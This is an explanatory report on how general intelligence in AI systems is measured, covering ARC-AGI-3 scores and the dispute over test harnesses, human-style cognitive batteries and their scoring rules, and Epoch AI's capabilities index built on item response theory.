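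The foundation often says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two people out of ten solved each one, not that a typical person would score 100%. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. A score of 50% may therefore be about what an average person gets, and shouldn't be read as "half as good as a person". In *momom2's shortform*, the pseudonymous forum writer momom2 accuses the foundation of choosing its metric to guarantee high scores for people and low ones for machines. The scoring rule does favour people, because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level. But the accusation goes too far, since the early models barely finished any games and no reasonable scoring rule would have put them near human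 level.

Like Chollet's formula, RHAE ignores how much a system thinks between moves.

### From 0.5% to 99.9%

At launch, every leading model scored below 1%. The first version of the paper put Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in front with 0.37%, and the revised version of April put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in front with 0.50%. Such small differences say little about which model is better. By the summer they were no longer small:

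| Model | Date (2026) | Harness | Score on semi-private games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | Standard | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Standard | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The last two rows come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September, the day OpenAI began to release the model. Both rows show the same model on the same games. The gap between them comes from the choice of harness, which has been disputed since ARC-AGI-3 launched.

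The foundation had originally wanted as little harness as possible. It gave every model the same short prompt, saying that the model was playing a game and should try to win, and carried the text of each reply over to the next turn. It argued that a truly general system shouldn't need special help with a new task. To show what such help does, it had hired researchers to build harnesses with access to three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. One harness, from Duke University, let the model write Python code to search its record of past moves. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, TR87, but stayed at 0% on another, BP35.

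*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such harnesses work on games their builders have seen and fail on others. The two quoted results don't quite show this, because neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three games the paper says the builders had. They do show that the right harness can help an unchanged model enormously, and that the help can vary widely from game to game.

In July, OpenAI objected that the official setup handicapped its models. They do much of their reasoning in private messages before they reply, and the harness deleted these messages after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. *Retained reasoning*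 keeps the private messages from turn to turn, and *compaction* summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI's score of 38.3% and Claude Opus 5's 30.16% don't show which model is better, because they come from different sets of games. OpenAI's score, which drew headlines because it was higher, is for the public games, and the foundation considers these easier than the semi-private games used for Claude Opus 5.

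Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point about settings. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but thought this was acceptable if everyone reports the settings and the cost.

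The foundation now reports two numbers. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning and compacts long histories, as OpenAI had asked. Astra's results in the two differ in more than the headline score:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
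|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

With the Standard harness, Astra scores much higher when it thinks longer before each move, but with the adapter the effort setting hardly matters. Astra scores 96.7% with the adapter even when reasoning effort is set to none, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The adapter runs also cost less, because Astra remembers its plan and has less to work out at each turn, and because it makes fewer wrong moves and so takes fewer turns.

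OpenAI, ARC Prize and TNW interpret the gap differently. Since July, OpenAI has argued that a benchmark always tests a model together with its settings, so evaluators should use the settings that customers use. By that standard, 99.9% is the meaningful figure. ARC Prize keeps both results, clearly labeled. It calls Astra a step change in what frontier models can do but says it is not claiming that the model is AGI. TNW attributes the higher score to the harness and notes that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% as if both came from the same test.

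TNW is right about that comparison, but its headline overstates the case. In July, Sol scored only 38.3% on easier games, even with retained reasoning and compaction. Much of the gap between that score and Astra's 99.9% must therefore come from Astra itself, or from the way OpenAI trained it. Astra also needed the adapter to reach 99.9%, since its best score in the Standard harness is 62.7%.

Which number to use depends on the comparison. The adapter gives the fairer comparison with people, because the human testers remembered what they had been thinking a minute earlier. The Standard harness treats different companies' models more uniformly, although it disadvantages models that rely on their private reasoning. Astra reached or passed the human level with the adapter, and it used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. It may also have passed the average tester with the Standard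 harness, if OpenAI's estimate of 48% is about right for the harder games too.

The results compare less favorably with human performance when efficiency includes cost. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games, whereas the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 to $21 per attempt.

More specialised harnesses have since raised older models' scores on the public games to nearly 100%. Zeng and colleagues' harness, also called Schema, has the model write its theory of the game as a program. The harness checks the program against every move so far, uses it to search for a plan, and stops the plan as soon as the real game differs from the program's prediction. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% on the public games in an ordinary coding harness and 99.2% in Schema. The method suits RHAE well because RHAE doesn't count moves made inside the program.

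An elaborate harness may not be necessary. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol play as a coding agent that kept a plain-text description of each game. At maximum effort, it finished every public level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. Rodionov warns that the games predate Sol and may have been in its training data, and claims only that the public set is saturated.

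The latest results, from autumn 2026, are mixed. Banwait lists several self-reported scores near 100% on the public games, none of them independently certified. One of these is 99.99% for GPT-5.5, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figure of 38.3% for that model's successor. The competition uses hidden games, and entries must use openly available models and run offline for at most nine hours on one graphics processor. Banwait's own system scored 16.53 under these limits, compared with 1.21 for the winner of the first interim prize in June, but such systems are still a long way from solving ARC-AGI-3.

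### Do the games test perception?

A person can take in a maze at a glance, but a model may receive it as 4,096 numbers. Banwait argues that the low scores reflect this difference rather than weak planning. He had Gemini 3.1 Pro play the first level of ls20 in several forms. Given raw numbers, the model kept running into walls and failed after 200 to 300 actions. Given a picture, it finished in 12 to 24 actions. When it could also write code, it needed 6, compared with about 10 for people. On a harder level, a picture alone was not enough, but the model finished in 6 actions when it also had a written briefing on the objects and rules.

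These are single trials on one game, as Banwait acknowledges. The briefing also told the player the rules, and discovering them is much of what ARC-AGI-3 is designed to test. His own system provides a better check. It includes a program that lists the objects in each frame and the geometric relations between them. On the public games, the system scored 59.4% in one pass without this list and 63.5% in another pass with it. The four-point gain is modest and partly due to chance.

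Other evidence also suggests that perception is only part of the problem. OpenAI nearly tripled Sol's score by improving its memory, although the model still received each frame as text. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize used AI tools to compare the models' recorded reasoning with a correct strategy for each game. Rodionov summarises the typical failures: models noticed what a move did but missed the general rule, mistook the game for a familiar one, or finished an early level without learning anything they could use later. A player who saw every frame clearly could still make all of these mistakes. However, a maze is hard to make out when it is presented as numbers, and some of the early models' failures probably happened for that reason.

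### Can one kind of game stand for general intelligence?

All the games in ARC-AGI-3 use coloured grids, follow fixed rules and have a definite end. ARC Prize concedes that this is far simpler than the real world, where goals are often vague and the same action can have different results. It defends the narrow format by arguing that knowledge of language or facts gives no advantage, so the games isolate the ability to learn something new. This argument depends on how far success in these games carries over to unfamiliar problems in other forms.

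So far, the only evidence on this comes from other games. Guanghan Ning's Witness is a private benchmark of interactive puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5, which had just quadrupled the record on ARC-AGI-3, scored 43.4 on Witness. It statistically tied with two other models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and its gain over the earlier Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning would expect this pattern if Anthropic had trained the model on similar games, but he cannot tell what data the company used. Unlike earlier models, Opus 5 was developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public.

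DiG-bench presents hidden rules through short strings of letters, numbers and symbols instead of coloured grids. When it appeared in August 2026, the best model won 71.4% of the games overall but only 40% in the two hardest tiers. At least one person had solved each game on the first attempt. Zeng and colleagues later ran GPT-6 Astra on the 21 public games. With a basic harness and maximum effort, it won 19, including two thirds of the games in the hardest tiers. Astra can therefore discover rules outside coloured grids, though less completely than one would expect from its 99.9% score.

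A second doubt about generality arises because, once models do well on one version, the foundation releases another on which they do badly. Critics can take this as a sign that no score would ever satisfy the foundation. Chollet and colleagues present it as their method. They look for tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI, and they will accept that AGI has arrived when nobody can find any more. On that view, a high score on one version shows that AI has closed one gap with people, and the foundation said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that beating it would not prove AGI.

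This answers the charge of bad faith, but it limits what a score can mean. The designers choose kinds of task that current models are bad at, so a low score at launch shows that a weakness exists but not how much it matters elsewhere. Scores from different versions can't be combined into a long-term measure of progress, because the tasks and the scoring change. Even the final criterion, a failure to find tasks that people can do and machines can't, depends on effort and imagination, because such tasks might exist without anyone having found them.

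After Astra, ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and systems that improve themselves. Most people would fail such tests too, so the foundation would have to drop its requirement that tasks be easy for humans, or find simpler versions that ordinary people can do.

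## Test batteries modelled on human mental abilities

The ARC-AGI puzzles and games test one ability, working out the rules of an unfamiliar task, in one format. Clinical intelligence tests for people cover a wider range of abilities through a battery of short tests, such as vocabulary, memory for digits and mental rotation of shapes. Psychologists have spent a century studying how results on these short tests relate to each other. Two groups of AI researchers have used research on the human mind to decide what a test of general intelligence in machines should contain.

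### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

When psychologists give many mental tests to many people, those who do well on one tend to do well on the others, but some scores are more closely related than others. For example, a person's vocabulary predicts their general knowledge better than it predicts how fast they can cross out every letter *e* on a page. Factor analysis is a statistical method that explains such patterns in terms of a smaller number of underlying abilities.

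The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, arranges the results of this research in three levels. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) outlines Kevin McGrew's version, which has more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom level, such as memory span (the number of items a person can repeat in order after hearing them once). The middle level has 16 broad abilities, including fluid reasoning, acquired knowledge, short-term memory and processing speed, as well as smell, touch and movement. The top level is the general factor, g, which reflects what all the tests have in common.

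*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls CHC the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. Almost every major clinical intelligence test has followed it, openly or implicitly, since the early 2000s. Psychologists still argue about parts of the theory, but few rival theories rest on as much data.

### An AGI score out of 100

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, McGrew among them, define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To turn this into a score, they start from the 16 broad abilities and drop six physical or sensory ones. They also merge general with specialist knowledge and split long-term memory into storage and retrieval, which leaves ten abilities. Each is worth 10 points, and a system with all 100 counts as AGI.

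| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Complete a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Repeat a short list of words | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a phone number after two days | 0 | 0 |
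| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil in one minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms match | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 scored zero in four abilities and GPT-5 in only one, long-term memory storage. To test this ability, the examiner must open a new session, switch off external tools and ask about things the system encountered 48 hours or a week earlier. GPT-5 could keep track of a long document during a conversation, but it earned no points for remembering anything afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortion" for a strength that covers for a weakness, such as using very long conversations in place of lasting memory or looking facts up on the web to avoid inventing them.

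Of the 30 points that separate the two models, 10 come from seeing and hearing, and two more from remembering images and matching them with sounds or words. The GPT-4 that Hendrycks and colleagues assessed could not process images or sound. A large part of the gain therefore came from adding the ability to process them, and only some of it from better thinking.

The points are coarse, because most depend on a pass mark. For part of the reasoning score, Hendrycks and colleagues use Raven's Progressive Matrices, an old intelligence test in which the test-taker chooses the missing piece of a pattern. They have two private sets of these puzzles and present the patterns both as pictures and in words. In each form, a system gets no points if it does worse than the median person, one point from the 50th percentile and two from the 90th. A model at the 49th percentile therefore gets the same zero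 as one that answers at random. GPT-4 got zero for reasoning because it missed every pass mark, but it may still have solved a fair number of the problems.

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed dataset, so that anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time. This makes the score harder to game, since developers don't know the exact questions. It also means that two careful graders may give the same system different scores, and the published totals have no margins of error.

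It is also unclear what an ordinary adult would score. Full marks in mathematics require competition-level algebra and multivariate calculus. One memory task requires recalling a set of 10 to 20 words after two days with at least 90% accuracy, which many well-educated people would fail. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything in the battery. A score of 57% therefore compares a system with an unusually accomplished adult rather than a typical one.

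The two totals are also out of date. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model*, from November, still used the scores in the original paper. In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues thought it unlikely that any system would reach 100% within a year. Without an official score for a newer model, nobody has properly tested that forecast or whether the battery is useful for tracking progress.

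### How the averaging rule changes the result

Adding up ten scores lets a strength in one ability make up for a weakness in another. A system that scores 60% in all ten abilities has the same arithmetic mean as one that scores 100% in six and 0% in four, though the second might be unable to remember, see, hear or reason.

Two other ways of combining the ten scores distinguish these systems. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the scores, so a single zero makes it zero. The minimum is the score for the weakest ability. Both give 60% for the first system and 0% for the second.

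Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats these rules as points on one scale. His formula, for scores s₁ to s₁₀ between 0 and 1, is:

M(p) = [ (s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10 ]^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores count for more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, gives the harmonic mean at p = −1, and approaches the minimum as p falls without limit. Fourati does not pick one value. He averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1 and uses the result as his combined score. Here are four invented profiles under each rule:

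| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum | Fourati's combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten abilities at 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Five at 90%, five at 30% | 60% | 52% | 30% | 52% |
| Six at 100%, four at 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 38% |

On the combined score, GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. Fourati puts GPT-5's arithmetic mean at 58%, one point above the total in *A Definition of AGI*. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, but he reports 16% for GPT-5, which has a zero, because he replaces every zero with one millionth to keep the formula from breaking down. If he had used a billionth, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 8%, and if he had used one hundredth, about 39%. The combined score also depends on this choice, though less. Because the pass marks turn modest ability into zero, and a zero lowers the result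 so much, a small difference in performance can look enormous.

Fourati supports the 24% figure for GPT-5 by citing ARC-AGI-2, where versions of the model scored between 10% and 18%, closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence because the percentages measure different things, and nothing in how the scales were built suggests that their scores should match.

The last row of the table shows a more basic problem. Fourati's rule ranks a system with nine perfect abilities and one missing below a system that scores 40% in everything. That may be right if the missing ability is memory. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile with the total. But a person deaf from birth could score close to zero for auditory processing, and the minimum would then absurdly put their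 general intelligence at or near zero. People can do without some of the ten abilities much better than others, and no rule that treats all ten alike can reflect this.

*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) proposes giving more weight to abilities that are central to human intelligence. The weights start from each ability's g-loading, a measure of how strongly it correlates with the general factor in people, and are adjusted for which abilities others depend on. In the paper's illustrative scheme, reasoning counts for 14%, working memory for 12%, long-term storage for 7% and speed for 6%. With these weights, GPT-5's total rises from 57% to about 64%.

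Reynolds's main example of what equal weighting gets wrong is a system that cannot retain anything, which he thinks lacks something essential to intelligence. Yet his own scheme reduces the penalty for having no long-term storage from 10 points to 7. Weights determine how many points a system loses for a weakness, but they cannot make any single ability a requirement. A rule could set minimum scores for memory and reasoning and let the other abilities compensate for one another, although someone would still have to justify the choice of requirements.

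Reynolds also proposes testing a system more than once. If a model scores 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow, without access to the earlier conversation, the first score overstated what it can reliably do. He suggests measuring whether a system's pattern of strengths stays the same when conditions change, whether it keeps what it has learned, and whether it corrects its errors over repeated attempts.

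Scores depend heavily on how a battery weights each ability. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) also derives a generality score from CHC theory, but it assigns half the total to sensory and motor ability. A system with no senses or body could not score above 50%, however well it reasoned. Hendrycks and colleagues give no points for movement or touch.

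### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem of weights by not computing a total score. Their March 2026 proposal lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

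The list overlaps with the CHC abilities, but Burnell and colleagues draw on laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients as well as test scores. Hendrycks and colleagues award up to 10 points for speed. Burnell and colleagues leave it off their list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, and would measure it separately across all ten faculties.

The protocol has three steps. First, evaluators give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks vary in format, and some are easy for people. They should be secret, and an independent third party should check them and the results. Second, a large, representative sample of adults does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Third, evaluators work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms in each faculty and publish the ten percentiles side by side, with an uncertainty estimate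 for each.

Burnell and colleagues doubt that existing benchmarks could cover this whole framework. They find gaps in areas such as attention and learning, and many of the good benchmarks are public, which exposes them to contamination. They also criticize earlier attempts to measure AGI, including those of Chollet and of Hendrycks and colleagues, for testing too little of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people.

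The profile can show that a system is above the human median in all ten faculties. According to Burnell and colleagues, such a system can match at least half of the human sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but the system is only certain to match a person in all ten if that person is below the median in every one, and few people are. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, the share would be one in 11. By the same calculation, only one person in 11 would be above the median in all ten, so most people would not meet the standard that the system meets. The profile conveys both facts, but shortening it to "better than half of humanity" would lose them.

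Burnell and colleagues include a system's built-in tools because they want to test what people will actually use. They also have practical reasons, since companies often don't disclose how their systems work and it may be impossible to separate the model from the rest of the system. They add that the brain, too, consists of connected parts with different functions. Hendrycks and colleagues switch off web search and other external tools in many of their tests to measure what the model itself remembers.

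Each approach measures something different, and the difference matters most for memory. An assistant might save notes about its user to a file and read them before each conversation. Someone deciding whether to rely on the assistant cares only that it remembers. But the model itself has not changed, which matters to anyone asking whether it can learn from experience. Burnell and colleagues leave the choice of approach to the designers of each test.

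Their paper contains no scores for real systems, and its example profiles are hypothetical. They say they are working with academic researchers to build secret tests for the faculties that lack them. Until those tests and the human data exist, nobody can carry out the full measurement that the framework specifies.

### Whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine

A test can measure different things in different groups of people. If a mathematics test uses long English sentences, people still learning English will score lower than fluent speakers who are equally good at mathematics. A test has *measurement invariance* across two groups when people of equal ability can expect the same score, whichever group they belong to. Without it, the groups' scores may differ for reasons unrelated to the ability, or may be equal even though their abilities differ.

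The battery by Hendrycks and colleagues includes a typical memory-span item: "Apple, 9, Truck, 3, Lamp, 6. What was the number after Truck?" A person who hears the list must hold it in mind, and most people begin to fail at around seven items. A language model still has the whole list in its input when it answers, like a person with the list on a sheet of paper, who could handle 600 items almost as easily as six. The item therefore measures how much a person can hold in mind, but in a model it measures something closer to the ability to look up a word in a text.

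This affects what one can conclude from the score. Fourati points out that a weak working memory can hold back reasoning in people. A psychologist who sees a high working-memory score therefore has some reason to expect good reasoning. GPT-4, however, received full marks for working memory in text and zero for on-the-spot reasoning.

Tests designed for people can also understate a machine's abilities. The reading tasks include counting the letters in a word, and an adult who couldn't do this would probably be unable to read. GPT-4 scored zero on these tasks, yet got full marks for writing, which includes producing a well-structured essay. Language models receive text in chunks that are often longer than a letter, so they can use a word correctly without having direct access to its spelling.

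The same doubt applies to any IQ score for a chatbot. An IQ of 130 means that a person did better on a set of tests than about 98% of the population. Psychologists care about this because, in people, the tests also predict performance on other mental tasks. A program can get the score without being able to do those other tasks, as the simple IQ-test programs of 2003 showed. Saying that a chatbot "has an IQ of 130" assumes that the prediction also holds for a system that may have reached the same answers in another way.

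Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this objection. They write that reasoning tests strongly predict how people do on other cognitive tests, but that the correlation may not hold for AI systems. They give this as their reason for weighting all ten abilities equally and for treating Raven's matrices as a measure of abstract reasoning only. Burnell and colleagues similarly suspect that the division of human memory into short-term and long-term stores may not apply to machines, so they ask only how well a system keeps track of information over time. The objection applies more strongly to Reynolds's weights, which come from correlations among people. He presents them as a starting point until researchers can measure how AI abilities depend on each other.

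### Humans as the only worked-out example

The main reply to this objection is that no better starting point exists. Hendrycks and colleagues call humans the only existing example of general intelligence, and no other creature or machine has been studied as thoroughly. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that a company cannot quietly narrow the CHC list to the abilities in which its own model excels, because psychologists drew up the list before anyone argued about AGI. The same paper cautions that the adaptation of the tests and the weights are new choices made for AI, and that the age of the theory does not justify them.

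The reply works well as a defence of the list. A catalogue of human abilities is a good place to look for gaps in a system, and this one revealed that GPT-5 could not form lasting memories at a time when many benchmark scores were impressive. A system that cannot recall the next day what a user told it has a real limitation, whatever the cause, and evaluators can find that limitation without assuming anything about g or how abilities correlate in machines.

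Even as a list, however, CHC can miss abilities, because factor analysis finds only those in which people differ. If all healthy adults do something equally well, their scores on it don't vary, and no factor appears. Human intelligence may rely on many such abilities, such as keeping track over a whole day of what one is doing and why. A machine could lack one of them and still do well on every test in the battery. Burnell and colleagues' taxonomy is less likely to miss these abilities because it draws on experiments and studies of brain damage, which can reveal an ability that nearly everyone shares.

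Humans are the only example of general intelligence, but that is no reason to think that a machine at the 90th percentile on Raven's matrices has the same ability as a person with that score. Researchers would have to establish that separately, by checking whether different tests of the same ability agree across many AI systems and whether low scores predict failures in practical work. Some have begun the first check by applying factor analysis to AI scores. Until both questions have good answers, a human-style battery is more useful for finding what a system cannot do than for measuring how intelligent it is.

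## The Epoch Capabilities Index: many benchmarks on one scale

The battery by Hendrycks and colleagues has official scores for only two models. An aggregate index such as Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can cover far more because it reuses published scores. The ECI is based on the method of Ho and colleagues. Google DeepMind funded their paper, but the index belongs to Epoch alone, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

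Averaging the scores, the obvious way to combine benchmarks, fails when models have taken different tests. A model that scores 90% on two easy benchmarks would rank above one that scores 45% on two very hard ones. Even a benchmark that two models share may not separate them if it is too hard or too easy for both. GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Two much later models, o1 and o3, would both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

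### Capability, difficulty and slope

Ho and colleagues assume that three numbers determine the score a model can expect on a benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The function σ (sigma) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The score is one half when capability equals difficulty, so a benchmark's difficulty is the capability a model needs to score 50% on it. The slope, α (alpha), sets how quickly scores rise around that point.

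In the paper, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, o3 has 2.51 and the original GPT-4 has 1.60. The formula gives them these scores on three invented benchmarks:

| Model | C | Medium (D = 2, α = 4) | Easy (D = 0, α = 1) | Very hard (D = 4, α = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 93.1% | 93.4% | 0.4% |
| o3 | 2.51 | 88.5% | 92.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 16.8% | 83.2% | under 0.1% |

GPT-5 leads o3 by almost five percentage points on the medium benchmark, by less than one point on the easy one, and by about a fifth of a point on the very hard one. If each benchmark had 100 questions, the last two gaps would each be less than one question. The difference in capability is the same in all three columns, but only the medium benchmark is likely to show it.

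The slope reflects how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a model that can solve one can solve most of them, so scores rise steeply once models reach that level. A mix of easy and hard questions gives a gentler slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the scale of the published index. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of similar strength, while WeirdML is informative over a wider range of capability. Moving from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

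### Linking models that never took the same test

The formula comes from item response theory (IRT), which researchers developed to compare students who sit different exams. A score of 70% on an easy exam is not directly comparable to 50% on a hard one. But if some students answer questions from both exams, their results show how much harder one is than the other. IRT uses this overlap to estimate every student's ability and every question's difficulty together.

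Here models take the place of students, and whole benchmarks take the place of questions. Suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 1.5 and a new one has an unknown difficulty, and both have a slope of 4. One model scores 80% on the old benchmark and 20% on the new one. A score of 80% means that α(C − D) is about 1.39, so the model's capability is 1.39/4, or about 0.35, above the old benchmark's difficulty, at about 1.85. The 20% score puts the new benchmark's difficulty 0.35 above the model's capability, at about 2.2. If a newer model scores 80% on the new benchmark, its capability is about 2.54. An early model that scored 50% on the old benchmark has a capability of 1.5. The calculation puts the early and newer models 1.04 apart, about as far as GPT-4 is from GPT-5, even though they were never tested on the same benchmark.

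Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, leaving out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. It estimates 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes from 1,324 scores, which is only about five scores per unknown.

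The scores alone cannot fix the scale. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty preserves the gaps between them, so every predicted score stays the same. Multiplying all capabilities and difficulties by 10 and dividing all slopes by 10 also leaves the predictions unchanged. Someone has to choose a zero and a unit, as Celsius did with the freezing and boiling points of water. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the published index, Epoch instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* specifies that the second anchor was originally GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort.

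Ordinary IRT uses answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues instead use the average score on each benchmark, because question-level results are often unavailable and they wanted to include as many kinds of task as possible. As a result, a benchmark's influence depends on how its questions are grouped. Splitting it into two halves of similar difficulty makes it count roughly twice, even though the models' answers are the same.

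In late 2026 Epoch moved to a Bayesian version of the method, which produces a range of plausible capabilities for each model instead of a single best fit. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives better-justified uncertainty estimates as a main reason for the change. Epoch now publishes the average of the range and a 90% interval. The two anchor models have no interval because their values are fixed by definition, so every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two.

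### Checking the index against other results

A scale built in this way will always produce a ranking, even if the ranking means little. One check is whether capabilities estimated from benchmarks can predict something that did not go into them. Ho and colleagues used METR's time horizons, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. They took about 60% of the models with a published horizon, fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon, and tested the line on the rest. The line is:

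time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

This gives a time horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. Ho and colleagues report an R² of 0.85, so capability accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has an R² of 0.75 on its own. Of the 38 benchmarks, 18 had enough models in common with METR's data for this comparison, and their median R² was 0.62. Some, including SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real programming problems, predicted the horizons less accurately than simply guessing the average.

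Six single benchmarks scored higher than the index as predictors of time horizons. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but from only about ten models, and none of the six had more than 13. Small samples can easily produce such high figures by chance. The index is a good predictor of time horizons and probably a safer choice than any one benchmark, though the evidence doesn't establish that it is the best. This comparison also checks the index against other tests, since METR's tasks have clear goals and a scoring rule too. It doesn't show how well the index would predict the results a company gets from using a model in its work.

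A second check compares predicted and actual scores on the component benchmarks. The average R² is 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. Some of the errors are systematic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than predicted from its general capability, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrated on programming while Google DeepMind put more effort into images.

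### How fast the best models are improving

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 in November 2026, which is higher than the trend among reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. The record is 24 points above GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. That is an average gain of about 19 points a year over fifteen months, but a rate calculated from two models depends heavily on the choice of models.

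Estimates based on more models are somewhat lower. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 2026 Data* (2026), a secondary report, gives about 15.5 points a year, up from roughly 8 before 2024. Ho and colleagues had found a similar acceleration on their own scale, on which the best models gained 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and 0.69 a year afterwards. In simulations, their method for detecting accelerations usually picked up a doubling of speed within two or three months, but it also gave a false alarm 38% of the time when progress was steady. They recommend using it to decide when to investigate further.

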